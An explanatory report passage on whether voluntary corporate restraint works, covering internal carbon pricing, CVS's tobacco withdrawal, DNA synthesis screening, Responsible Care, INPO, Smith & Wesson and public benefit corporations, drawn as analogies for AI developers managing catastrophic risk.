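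A change in policy is a better test than a comparison between countries. In June 2017, the US government announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting global warming. Lyu and colleagues matched US companies with similar companies elsewhere and found that the US companies became less likely to use an internal carbon price after the announcement. The announcement reduced the chance that companies would have to pay for their emissions, but it didn't change the harm from each tonne of carbon. Two measures that tightened climate policy, Britain's 2019 law requiring net-zero emissions by 2050 and Canada's new federal carbon charge, had no measurable effect on companies' internal prices, perhaps because companies needed longer to respond.

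Companies can also use voluntary action to avoid regulation. In the 1990s, the Edison Electric Institute, which represents US electricity companies, argued that its members' voluntary emission goals made government rules unnecessary (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026, *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*).

### Did emissions fall?

The most favourable result comes from *Is internal carbon pricing an agent of change in the green transition?* (2026), which covers 57 companies from 2009 to 2021. It reports that companies significantly reduced their emissions after adopting an internal price. Total emissions fell by "2.677 times", with 2.351 from direct emissions and 0.326 from purchased energy. These figures are probably amounts in some unit, such as millions of tonnes, because the two smaller ones add up exactly to the larger, which ratios generally would not.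 They can't be ordinary multiples, because a company can't cut its emissions by more than 100%. The result is therefore evidence that emissions fell, but the figures don't show by what proportion.

The much larger study by Lyu and colleagues is less encouraging. Direct emissions grew more slowly at companies with an internal carbon price, by 22% to 25% of the average growth rate. For example, growth of 4% a year would become about 3%. Total emissions did not fall measurably. Among companies with a price, those with higher prices went on to have lower carbon intensity (emissions per dollar of revenue) but higher total emissions, which can happen when revenue grows faster than intensity falls.

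EDHEC Climate Institute's *Internal Carbon Pricing* examines whether some companies announce an internal carbon price mainly for show. It uses CDP's 2016 survey, in which companies with a price reported whether it had affected any business decisions and whether they were building it into their targets. Disclosing a price was not associated with a later fall in carbon intensity. Companies that said the price had already changed decisions were somewhat more likely to reduce it, though the evidence was weak. The link was clearer for companies building the price into their targets. The institute acknowledges that some of these companies may have relabelled cuts they were already planning.

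There is some evidence that these companies gave up profit. Lyu and colleagues found that companies with an internal carbon price later earned slightly lower profits, with a return on assets of about 1.78% a quarter, compared with an average of 1.83%. US companies also shifted investment away from their most profitable divisions after adopting a price. That would make sense if those divisions were the dirtiest, but Lyu and colleagues did not observe whether they were. However, the level of the price made no difference to profits. If the price itself reduced profits, a company that charged itself $100 a tonne should lose more than one that charged $5, so part of the difference in profits may reflect the kind of company that adopts a price.

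### Cuts that would have happened anyway

All of these studies face a selection problem, because companies choose whether to set an internal carbon price, and those that do differ from the rest in ways that also affect emissions. In Trinks and colleagues' data, companies with a price scored an average of 84 out of 100 for environmental performance, compared with 52 for those without, and emitted almost five times as much. A company that expects a carbon tax has reason both to adopt an internal price and to cut its emissions. A company that has already decided to close its coal plants can announce a high price at little cost. In both cases, emissions would fall after the announcement even if managers ignored the price.

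Aldy and colleagues show how easily researchers can overstate or understate the effect of an internal carbon price. Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes a year, and the first tonne it cuts costs $1, the second $2, and so on. A $30 carbon tax makes it cut 30 tonnes, since cutting the 31st would cost more than paying the tax. If the company also announces an internal price of $30, it still cuts 30 tonnes. The internal price has no effect, but a researcher who overlooked the tax would credit it with the whole cut. If the internal price were $40, including the tax, the company would cut 40 tonnes, of which only ten would be voluntary.

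Now suppose that the owners of an identical company in a country with no carbon tax adopt a $30 internal price out of conviction, and it also cuts 30 tonnes. A researcher who compared the two companies might conclude that the voluntary price had no effect, because both emit 70 tonnes, even though it caused the entire cut.

Separating the two influences requires detailed information about each company's plants and the laws that apply to them. Aldy and colleagues have begun with a database of 2,986 listed US companies, drawn from the companies' own reports. About 1,000 had adopted emission targets by 2024, and nearly 700 of these had promised to reach net zero. Some promises are explicitly conditional on government policy. Constellation Energy, for example, aims to generate only carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements".

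### BP's internal market

The oil company BP had an internal carbon price long before most other companies. In 1998, its chief executive, John Browne, promised to cut emissions from BP's operations to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. BP gave each business unit a limited number of emission permits and let the units trade them. A refinery that could cut emissions cheaply could sell permits to an oil field that could not, so BP would meet its target at the lowest cost.

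A pilot began that year, and trading covered the whole company in 2000. The average price rose from about $8 a tonne in 2000 to about $40 in 2001 as units ran short of permits. Lyu and colleagues cite the scheme as an early demonstration that internal prices can support emission cuts, but also that it is hard to set the right number of permits and keep prices stable.

BP announced in 2002 that it had met its target eight years early, and it stopped the trading. The company estimated that the cuts had increased its value by about $650 million, largely because it wasted less energy and sold gas that it had previously burned off or released. Like Yale's building managers, BP's engineers had found savings that nobody had looked for. The cuts did reduce harm, but the target was easy to meet and required no sacrifice.

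The target also left out the emissions from customers burning the fuel that BP sold, which are far larger than those from BP's operations. An AI developer could similarly price the risk of accidents in its own laboratories but ignore what customers do with its models.

### The Chicago Climate Exchange

BP could end its scheme whenever it liked. The Chicago Climate Exchange, which the economist Richard Sandor opened in 2003, was designed to make voluntary cuts harder to abandon. No company had to join, but members signed a legally binding contract to reduce their emissions, eventually to 6% below a baseline from around 2000. Members that cut more than they had promised could sell the surplus to those that fell short. Members included Ford, the chemical company DuPont and the electricity producer American Electric Power.

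The price of a permit passed $7 a tonne in 2008, when many traders expected Congress to create a national carbon market in which early cuts might count. The recession then reduced industrial emissions, which left members with more permits than they needed, and the Senate gave up on the national scheme in 2010. By then a permit cost about ten cents or less. At ten cents, a company that exceeded its limit by a million tonnes could buy enough permits to cover the excess for $100,000. The exchange ended its trading in members' permits at the end of 2010, when their commitments expired.

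Binding contracts solved one problem that competition creates, because each member knew the others had made enforceable promises. But the contracts did not bind rivals that stayed out, and members had agreed only to cuts they thought they could afford. Much of the carbon price reflected hopes for a law that was never passed.

### Microsoft's carbon fee

Microsoft's fee has lasted much longer than either of these schemes, and the company kept it while building data centres for AI. Microsoft set its first internal carbon price in 2012. It emphasizes that each division pays for its emissions, unlike with a "shadow fee", and that the money funds environmental improvements. In 2019, the company announced an increase to $15 a tonne, almost double the previous rate (Trellis, 2019). Microsoft (2022) then announced a fee of $100 a tonne for business travel and promised yearly increases until 2030.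 More recent figures in Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft, Autodesk and SwissRe among companies with highest internal carbon fees* are $100 for travel and $15 for other emissions.

Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) shows what happened to the company's emissions. The last column is calculated from the others:

| Year to June | Emissions, million tonnes | Electricity use, million megawatt-hours | Revenue, $ billion | Tonnes emitted per $1 million of revenue |
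|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 143 | 90 |
| 2024 | 16.2 | 29.8 | 245 | 66 |
| 2025 | 20.3 | 37.0 | 282 | 72 |

Microsoft's emissions rose by 58% in five years, although the company had promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. Its emissions per dollar of revenue fell by about a fifth over the same period. This fits the pattern Lyu and colleagues found, in which efficiency improves but total emissions keep rising.

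Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) attributes the latest year's 25% jump in emissions mainly to the expansion of its data centres and a change in how it buys renewable power. A company can buy a certificate from an existing wind farm and count its own electricity as clean, even though the wind farm would have produced the same power anyway. Microsoft paused its use of such certificates to concentrate on contracts that add new clean power to the grid. Its emissions from purchased energy rose from 0.3 million to 2.7 million tonnes, which accounts for 60% of the year's increase. Part of the jump therefore came from counting existing emissions more accurately.

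The fee was too small to have much influence on whether Microsoft built a data centre. Each megawatt-hour the company used in 2025 caused about a third of a tonne of emissions on the local grid, ignoring its clean-power contracts. A fee of $15 a tonne adds about $5 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, or half a cent per kilowatt-hour. At $190 a tonne, it would add about six cents per kilowatt-hour, enough to affect where a company builds and how it gets its power. Even if Microsoft had charged $15 a tonne for all of its 20.3 million tonnes, its divisions would have paid about $300 million, or 0.1% of revenue.

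Microsoft estimates that its 2025 emissions would have been much higher, at 34 million tonnes, without its clean electricity, cleaner fuels and more efficient devices. The estimate comes from the company's own modelling, which doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, was due to its internal carbon fee.

To make up for emissions it can't avoid, Microsoft pays other companies to take carbon out of the air, for example by planting forests or capturing carbon dioxide from power plants that burn wood. In 2025 it signed contracts for 29 such projects, which it expects to remove more than 45 million tonnes over the next three decades. Spread evenly, that is about 1.5 million tonnes a year, or 7% of its 2025 emissions. Microsoft's *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026) puts the total contracted since June 2023 at more than 78 million tonnes.

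In April 2026, Microsoft employees began telling carbon removal suppliers that purchases were on hold, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). One anonymous source said that employees had given financial reasons in one case. Three days later, the company's chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, replied that the programme "has not ended", but her statement did not directly deny a pause in new purchases (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It’s Axing Its Carbon Business*, 2026). Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) later found that employees had told at least three suppliers that Microsoft was shelving contracts under negotiation. By July, Nakagawa was playing down the reports, saying there had been "no change" in Microsoft's interest in long-term removal, according to Trellis.

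Whatever Microsoft decides, the episode shows that a voluntary market can be fragile. The company accounted for about 90% of the carbon-removal market in 2025, according to figures in ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases*. Suppliers had built their businesses around one customer's voluntary purchases, and a few phone calls from its staff were enough to alarm them. The purchases were also at risk just as Microsoft was spending heavily on AI. A small fee can survive such a period because it costs the owners almost nothing, but a more expensive commitment uses money that could go to data centres.

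### Why catastrophic AI risk is harder to price

Carbon is an unusually easy external cost for a company to price. Companies can calculate most of their emissions from fuel bills, electricity meters and purchasing records, and outside accountants can check the results, as Deloitte did for Microsoft's 2025 figures. Microsoft's total for that year is 20.3 million tonnes by its own method and 21.1 million by the standard one, a difference of 4%. The surcharges calculated earlier for AI risk differed ten-thousandfold depending on the probability assumed.

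Carbon emissions do their harm gradually, and a tonne does about the same damage whoever emits it. A company that set its internal carbon price too low for five years can raise it and pay to remove some of what it emitted. An AI developer that underestimated the risk of its model contributing to a pandemic might discover the mistake only when the pandemic began, and it could not pay to reverse the harm.

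Government policy is much of the reason companies set internal carbon prices, and often the source of the price they use. Mandatory schemes cover less than a quarter of the world's emissions, according to EDHEC Climate Institute, but they still give companies a market price to copy and a reason to expect more regulation. No government charges AI developers for the catastrophic risk they create. If AI developers behave like the US companies that lost interest in carbon prices after 2017, they may price that risk seriously only when they expect to be charged for it.

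A shadow price might still suit AI better than a fee on each token, because much of the risk comes from a few large decisions to build or release a model. Suppose a developer expects to earn $500 million from a release that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, so the release goes ahead. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the developer should add safeguards, restrict access or cancel the release. The exercise might also reveal cheap precautions that nobody had considered, as happened at BP.

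The developer's own staff would choose the probability of catastrophe, and they could set it low enough to approve every release. EDHEC Climate Institute's results suggest judging a shadow price by the decisions it affects rather than by the announced figure. Outsiders could not check whether the risk was 1 in 1,000, but a developer could tell them which releases its shadow price had delayed or cancelled, and what those decisions had cost.

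## Companies that limited sales of a dangerous product

Outsiders can see when a company stops selling a product or turns customers away, even if they don't know how it estimated the risk. Sometimes they can also find out where the customers went.

### CVS and tobacco

In September 2014, CVS, one of the largest US pharmacy chains, stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 shops. It also changed its name to CVS Health and began an advertising campaign to encourage smokers to quit. An article reposted by Clear The Air, an anti-smoking group in Hong Kong, estimates that CVS gave up $2 billion of business, less than 2% of its annual revenue. AJMC's *CVS Taking Tobacco From Stores Prompted Quit Attempts, Sales of Cigarettes Dropped* notes that earnings still rose the following year, thanks to the division that manages drug benefits for insurers and employers. CVS also had a commercial reason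 to stop selling cigarettes, because it wanted to be seen as a healthcare provider.

Smokers could still buy cigarettes at a petrol station or a rival pharmacy. Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, tested whether they did. They used data from households that regularly scanned their shopping for a market research company. They divided 8,952 cigarette-buying households by where they had shopped in the three months before the change, then counted how many went at least six months without buying cigarettes during the next year:

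| Where the household had bought cigarettes | Households | Share that stopped buying |
|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 31% |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 11% |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 19% |

The households that bought only at CVS were lighter smokers, so more of them might have stopped anyway. After adjusting for this and for differences such as income and education, Polinski and colleagues estimate that they were 38% more likely to stop than households that had never used CVS. The plausible range is wide, from 6% to 81%. Households that had bought both at CVS and elsewhere were no more likely to stop.

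Among households that bought cigarettes only at CVS, the share that stopped buying them rose from 17% the previous year to 27% after the withdrawal, while it stayed at 12% among all other households. If the withdrawal caused the whole rise, it led about 10% of the CVS-only households to stop. But these were only 29% of the households that had bought cigarettes at CVS, so the withdrawal would have led about 3% of the chain's cigarette-buying households to stop. Some of the rest may have smoked less without stopping.

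Polinski and colleagues also compared total cigarette sales in 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the retail market with sales in three states where it had no shops. Over eight months, smokers in the CVS states bought about five fewer packs each than expected, a total of 95 million packs, or 1% of sales by the study's estimate. This result is less secure than the household one. Sales in the two groups of states diverged gradually over the months after CVS stopped selling cigarettes, with no immediate drop, and something else could have caused that. Legal cannabis shops opened the same year in two of the three comparison states, Colorado and Washington.

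All the researchers worked for CVS, which paid for the study and approved it for publication. They could not separate the effect of empty shelves from that of the advertising campaign. Steven Schroeder, who runs a centre on quitting smoking at the University of California, San Francisco, called the impact modest but favourable, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did CVS's tobacco ban really cut smoking?*

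CVS reduced harm a little when it stopped selling cigarettes, but rival pharmacy chains, including Walgreens, kept selling them. San Francisco and Boston had already banned tobacco sales in all their pharmacies, and those bans did not depend on chains following a competitor's example.

Leakage was incomplete, presumably because some smokers bought cigarettes only when they were already at the till, and a small inconvenience was enough to stop them. Restricting a model may similarly deter someone who is just curious about hacking, but a criminal gang has more reason to look for another supplier.

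### DNA synthesis screening

Companies that make synthetic DNA are the closest parallel to frontier developers, because they check customers to prevent a catastrophe. A biologist sends a genetic sequence to one of these companies, which builds the DNA and ships it. Almost all orders are for ordinary research, but someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus might also order DNA.

In 2009, several leading makers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to check orders against a database of dangerous sequences and to verify customers' identities. Staff investigate orders that raise concern and can refuse them. No law required this. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that the US government first issued guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice.

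The consortium has long said that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. That doesn't mean 80% of companies screen, because the members include some of the largest firms and many small suppliers have never joined. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biological security work. One goal is for more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers.

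Companies publish little about what screening costs them. Free software can compare the sequences, so much of the expense is probably staff time spent on suspicious orders and unfamiliar customers. An investigation takes about as long for a cheap order as for an expensive one. If screening cost an average of $5 an order, it would add 1% to the cost of a $500 order but 10% to a $50 one. That percentage rises as DNA becomes cheaper. A supplier that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner.

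Suppliers that don't screen also limit what the others can achieve. If attackers picked a supplier at random, and companies with 80% of the market screened perfectly, four in five dangerous orders would fail. But an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would lose only a little time. Monrad and colleagues therefore want companies and governments not to disclose enough for a bad actor to identify the weak suppliers. This conflicts with the need for outsiders to check whether companies keep their promises, unless inspectors report in confidence.

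In an independent test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them filled orders that effective screening should have stopped. A supplier that fails such a test might still catch a careless attacker, but the result shows that the 80% figure is a poor measure of protection. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests.

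Nobody knows whether screening has reduced the risk. There is no public record of a mass-casualty attack using a pathogen built from mail-order DNA, but there was none before 2009 either. Suppliers can count the orders they refuse, but they can't tell how many of the customers behind them were dangerous or what those customers did next.

### From voluntary screening to rules

The US government has moved towards compulsory screening. In April 2024, the White House required recipients of federal life sciences research funding to buy from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's emergency preparedness office. But in May 2025, a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that such policy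 changes between administrations could weaken the market incentive to screen, and urged Congress to write the requirement into law.

The US government issued a replacement policy on November 5, 2026. It will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from officially approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The policy will be phased in over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he was unsure whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must implement the policy, would receive enough money.

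The policy doesn't cover researchers without federal funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes it will still lead suppliers to screen all their customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close the gap by passing legislation that has already been drafted. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials had called for compulsory screening of all orders in an open letter in the biotechnology magazine GEN (*Open Letter*, 2026).

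Rules elsewhere are also incomplete. Britain published screening guidance in 2024 but did not make it binding. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and member governments must agree to it before it becomes law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

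Requiring customers to buy only from approved suppliers would reverse the usual effect of competition, because a careless supplier would lose every customer bound by the requirement. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* uses this argument for compulsory screening, and Hopkins finds that the industry supports making the requirements law. Companies that have screened voluntarily for years therefore have a selfish reason to want their rivals forced to do the same.

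### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry tried to change the conduct of many companies at once. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion turned against chemical companies generally. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and the safe handling of chemicals. Every member had to adopt the codes, but each set its own targets and assessed its own progress. For example, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper.

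*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut toxic emissions faster than other companies. King and Lenox used government emissions records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what would be normal for its size and type of production.

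Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. They then improved no faster than non-members, and more slowly in some analyses. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that membership didn't help. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction even though companies outside the programme improved at least as much.

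King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. The association had never expelled a company for breaking the codes, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Membership could also make careless companies look careful. Customers and campaigners who can't tell the two apart have no way to reward the careful ones.

Later research with better methods found worse results for pollution but better results for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that joining Responsible Care raised a company's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. A companion article, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants,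 a fall of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

Self-interest could explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions drift over the neighbours and attract less attention. The programme may have helped companies avoid harm that they would largely have paid for themselves, but it did not get them to reduce the harm to outsiders.

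Members did gain some protection for their reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less damage to other chemical companies after the programme began. The trade association could therefore give its members much of what they wanted even if pollution did not fall. The programme required independent certification of every member from 2005 (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*), so the findings about its early years may not apply to later years.

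### INPO and the nuclear operators

US nuclear operators also faced a crisis of public trust after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than the commission's.

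INPO has no legal power over its members. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, describes how INPO relies on peer pressure instead. Its evaluation teams include engineers borrowed from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like. INPO grades each plant from 1 to 5 and reveals the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly rated plant has to explain what went wrong.

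A bad evaluation from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) embarrasses a utility and raises its insurance premiums, because INPO shares its evaluations with an insurer that the utilities own jointly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also act on serious problems. Philadelphia Electric's experience in the 1980s showed other utilities what could happen to a company that ignored INPO. INPO repeatedly warned the company about its Peach Bottom plant, where staff had been found asleep on duty. The commission ordered the plant to shut, INPO condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

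Nuclear operators also had less to fear from competition than chemical companies. King and Lenox, drawing on the political scientist Joseph Rees's history of INPO, point out that there were few operators and regulation limited competition between them. A household could not switch to a cheaper, less careful plant. Safety also saved operators money. INPO's 2010 budget came to a little under $1 million for each US reactor, while recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive whom Camacho interviewed. At those costs, INPO would pay for itself by preventing one such shutdown per reactor every ten years.

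The United States has had no comparable nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, but it's hard to say how much credit INPO deserves. Every utility joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and government regulation also became stricter after the accident. The evidence that INPO worked is mostly detailed accounts of how it changed particular plants and the judgement of people who know the industry. This is weaker evidence than the plant-by-plant comparisons that counted against Responsible Care.

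INPO told the congressional auditors that utilities would be less candid if the public could read its reports. But this secrecy may also have kept people living near the plants from learning of safety problems. The auditors found about 12 cases in two years in which the commission had not published a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

As new companies enter the industry, INPO may not be able to include them all. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, although another hoped to join that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, also in the pilot, said it was too early to commit to a system designed for larger reactors. Nieh has defended plans for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But INPO's influence depends partly on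 the commission's oversight, so if the commission reduces that oversight because INPO works well, INPO may become less effective.

### Smith & Wesson's agreement

Restraint can go badly for a company when its own customers oppose it, as it did for the gun maker Smith & Wesson. In March 2000, facing lawsuits from several cities, the company signed a safety agreement with the Clinton administration. The federal housing department announced that Smith & Wesson would fit locks to all its guns and develop "smart gun" technology for new handguns (HUD, 2000). The company also agreed to make its dealers more careful about background checks.

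The NRA (2000), the main US gun owners' lobby, called Smith & Wesson's deal "a futile act of craven self-interest", and many gun owners boycotted the company. Sales fell by 40%, according to HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits*, or by roughly half, according to a company spokesman quoted in Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (2001). Smith & Wesson closed two factories, and its British owner sold it in 2001 for $15 million, a fraction of what it had paid. Sturm, Ruger & Co. had already overtaken Smith & Wesson as the largest US handgun maker. The Bush administration then let the agreement lapse.

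Smith & Wesson was boycotted over fairly modest promises. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000), a statement from a gun-control group, points out that by the company's own account most of the terms described what it already did. There is little reason to think gun deaths fell, since the agreement was hardly put into practice and buyers could choose another brand. The boycott may still have had a lasting effect on the industry by showing other gun makers what a similar deal could cost them.

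### What separates the cases

CVS and Smith & Wesson both acted while their rivals carried on as before. Most of CVS's revenue came from people who weren't buying cigarettes and had no reason to object, whereas Smith & Wesson relied on gun owners, many of whom saw its agreement as a betrayal. Restraint is therefore more likely to last when the product or customers a company gives up are a small part of its business and the remaining customers don't mind. By this measure, an AI developer can more easily refuse a few suspicious users than add safeguards that annoy every programmer.

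Responsible Care survived for years even though its members polluted as much as other companies, partly because it required so little of them. INPO required more, and its members had reason to comply because expert inspectors could find out what they were doing and an insurer and a regulator could penalize carelessness. DNA suppliers have been checked only occasionally, through outside tests, and are only now beginning to face something like those penalties, through rules on which suppliers researchers may use.

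How easily buyers can switch suppliers also matters. Electricity customers couldn't leave a careful nuclear operator, and some smokers didn't bother to find another shop, but a determined attacker who is refused DNA has a strong reason to try elsewhere. Like nuclear operators, frontier developers are few and share the blame for one another's accidents, but their customers can switch more easily, as gun buyers can. Even Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which is hopeful about self-regulation programmes, finds that the effective ones rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

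## Public benefit corporations and mission drift: what studies have measured

A company can try to bind itself by writing a social purpose into its founding documents. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, introduced the form in 2013, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted it. If the form works, it gives directors a legal reason to consider harm to outsiders even when doing so costs shareholders money.

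### What Delaware law requires

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific benefit to people other than shareholders, which can be artistic, medical, scientific or almost anything else. Directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of everyone whom the company's conduct materially affects. The duty therefore covers external costs whatever benefit the charter names, so a PBC that promotes art must still consider neighbours affected by its pollution.

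The statute does not say how much weight directors must give each interest. One board might value a dollar of harm to outsiders at 90 cents and another at one cent, and both could say they had balanced the interests.

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the public's interests properly against shareholders' own. Other people the company injures can still claim damages in the ordinary way. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a listed company worth $1.75 trillion, $2 million is about a millionth of the shares, which a pension fund could easily hold. In an unlisted company of the same value, the shareholders would need $35 billion worth.

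Winning a suit against the directors is harder than getting into court. Directors meet their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) compares this standard with the lenient rule for directors of ordinary companies, under which courts very rarely find a breach without self-interest or bad faith.

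Suppose a PBC could earn $500 million by selling a new AI model to anyone, or $400 million by selling it only to vetted users. Its safety staff estimate that open sale would do $1 billion of expected harm to outsiders. If the directors read the estimate, discuss it and restrict the model, a shareholder who sues over the lost $100 million will almost certainly lose. But if they read it, decide that it is too speculative and sell to everyone, a shareholder who sues over the danger will probably lose too. That shareholder would have a better chance if the directors had never looked at the estimate, or if one of them had a private deal with a customer.

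Even a successful lawsuit might not worry the directors much. Dammann (2024) points out in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* that neglecting the public often costs shareholders nothing, so directors may owe no damages. A charter can also waive directors' liability for such decisions. Dammann compared the charters of 17 listed PBCs with those of 340 similar ordinary companies, and every one of them contained a liability waiver.

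Directors of an ordinary company could also restrict the model if they argued that a scandal would eventually hurt profits. Their legal position would be weaker if they admitted that the restriction would make shareholders poorer even in the long run. In 2010, a Delaware court ruled against the founders of the classified advertising site Craigslist, who had defended a measure against their shareholder eBay as a way to protect the site's public-service culture. The PBC form removes that difficulty for directors who already want to give up profit for safety, but it rarely forces other directors to do so.

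A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company does not have to publish the report or hire anyone to check it, unless its charter or bylaws require this. Companies can easily ignore even these duties. Dorff and colleagues cite a 2015 study of benefit corporations, the equivalent form in other states, in which only 8% of the sample had produced a report.

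Finally, Dammann explains that a PBC can give up that status with a board resolution and the votes of a simple majority of the outstanding shares. The board is a weak obstacle because shareholders elect the directors and can normally remove them.

### Who invests in PBCs

A PBC's future depends heavily on who its investors are, since shareholders choose the directors and can abolish its public benefit purpose. Dorff and colleagues searched for every investment in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019 and found 707 funding rounds in 295 companies, worth more than $2.5 billion. Ten companies received over half of the money, and the insurer Lemonade alone raised $480 million.

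Nine of the top ten investors in PBCs, ranked by the total size of the funding rounds they joined, were profit-seeking firms with no declared social aim, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. These firms have their own investors to repay, so they presumably expected normal returns from PBCs.

They put in less money at a time, however, especially once a company had grown. Dorff and colleagues compared the PBCs with other companies that the same investment firms had funded:

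| Stage of funding | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or incubator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.5 million | $7.1 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

PBCs still tended to receive smaller rounds after the researchers controlled for industry, year, stage and company age. Investors may have been limiting their exposure to an untested legal form. Round size doesn't measure the board seats or vetoes investors got in return, which could matter more to the mission than the money.

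PBCs that sold to consumers raised about $14 million each, roughly twice as much as other PBCs. Customers may have been willing to pay for good conduct, as in Besley and Ghatak's model, or the companies may have used the label mainly as advertising. Dorff and colleagues could not tell which.

Newer evidence suggests that PBCs no longer have a funding disadvantage. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, matched all Delaware PBCs registered by the end of 2024 to venture capital records. Among companies founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other Delaware start-ups. The average deal was also slightly larger for PBCs, at $20.3 million compared with $18.8 million. This doesn't directly contradict the medians in the table, because a few huge deals can raise an average. The PBCs in venture investors'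 portfolios were at least as likely to go public as the other companies they held.

Investors don't seem reluctant to accept the form either. Chen and Mezzanotti found 372 companies that converted to PBCs and raised venture capital. Nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, when the investors could usually have blocked the change.

Chen and Mezzanotti attribute much of this interest to investors who value social impact. After a venture firm raised a fund with a stated social aim, it was 13 percentage points more likely to invest in a PBC in a given year. In states that told their public pension funds to consider only financial returns, PBCs' share of venture deals fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%. New PBC registrations peaked at about 700 in 2020 and fell to about 400 in 2023.

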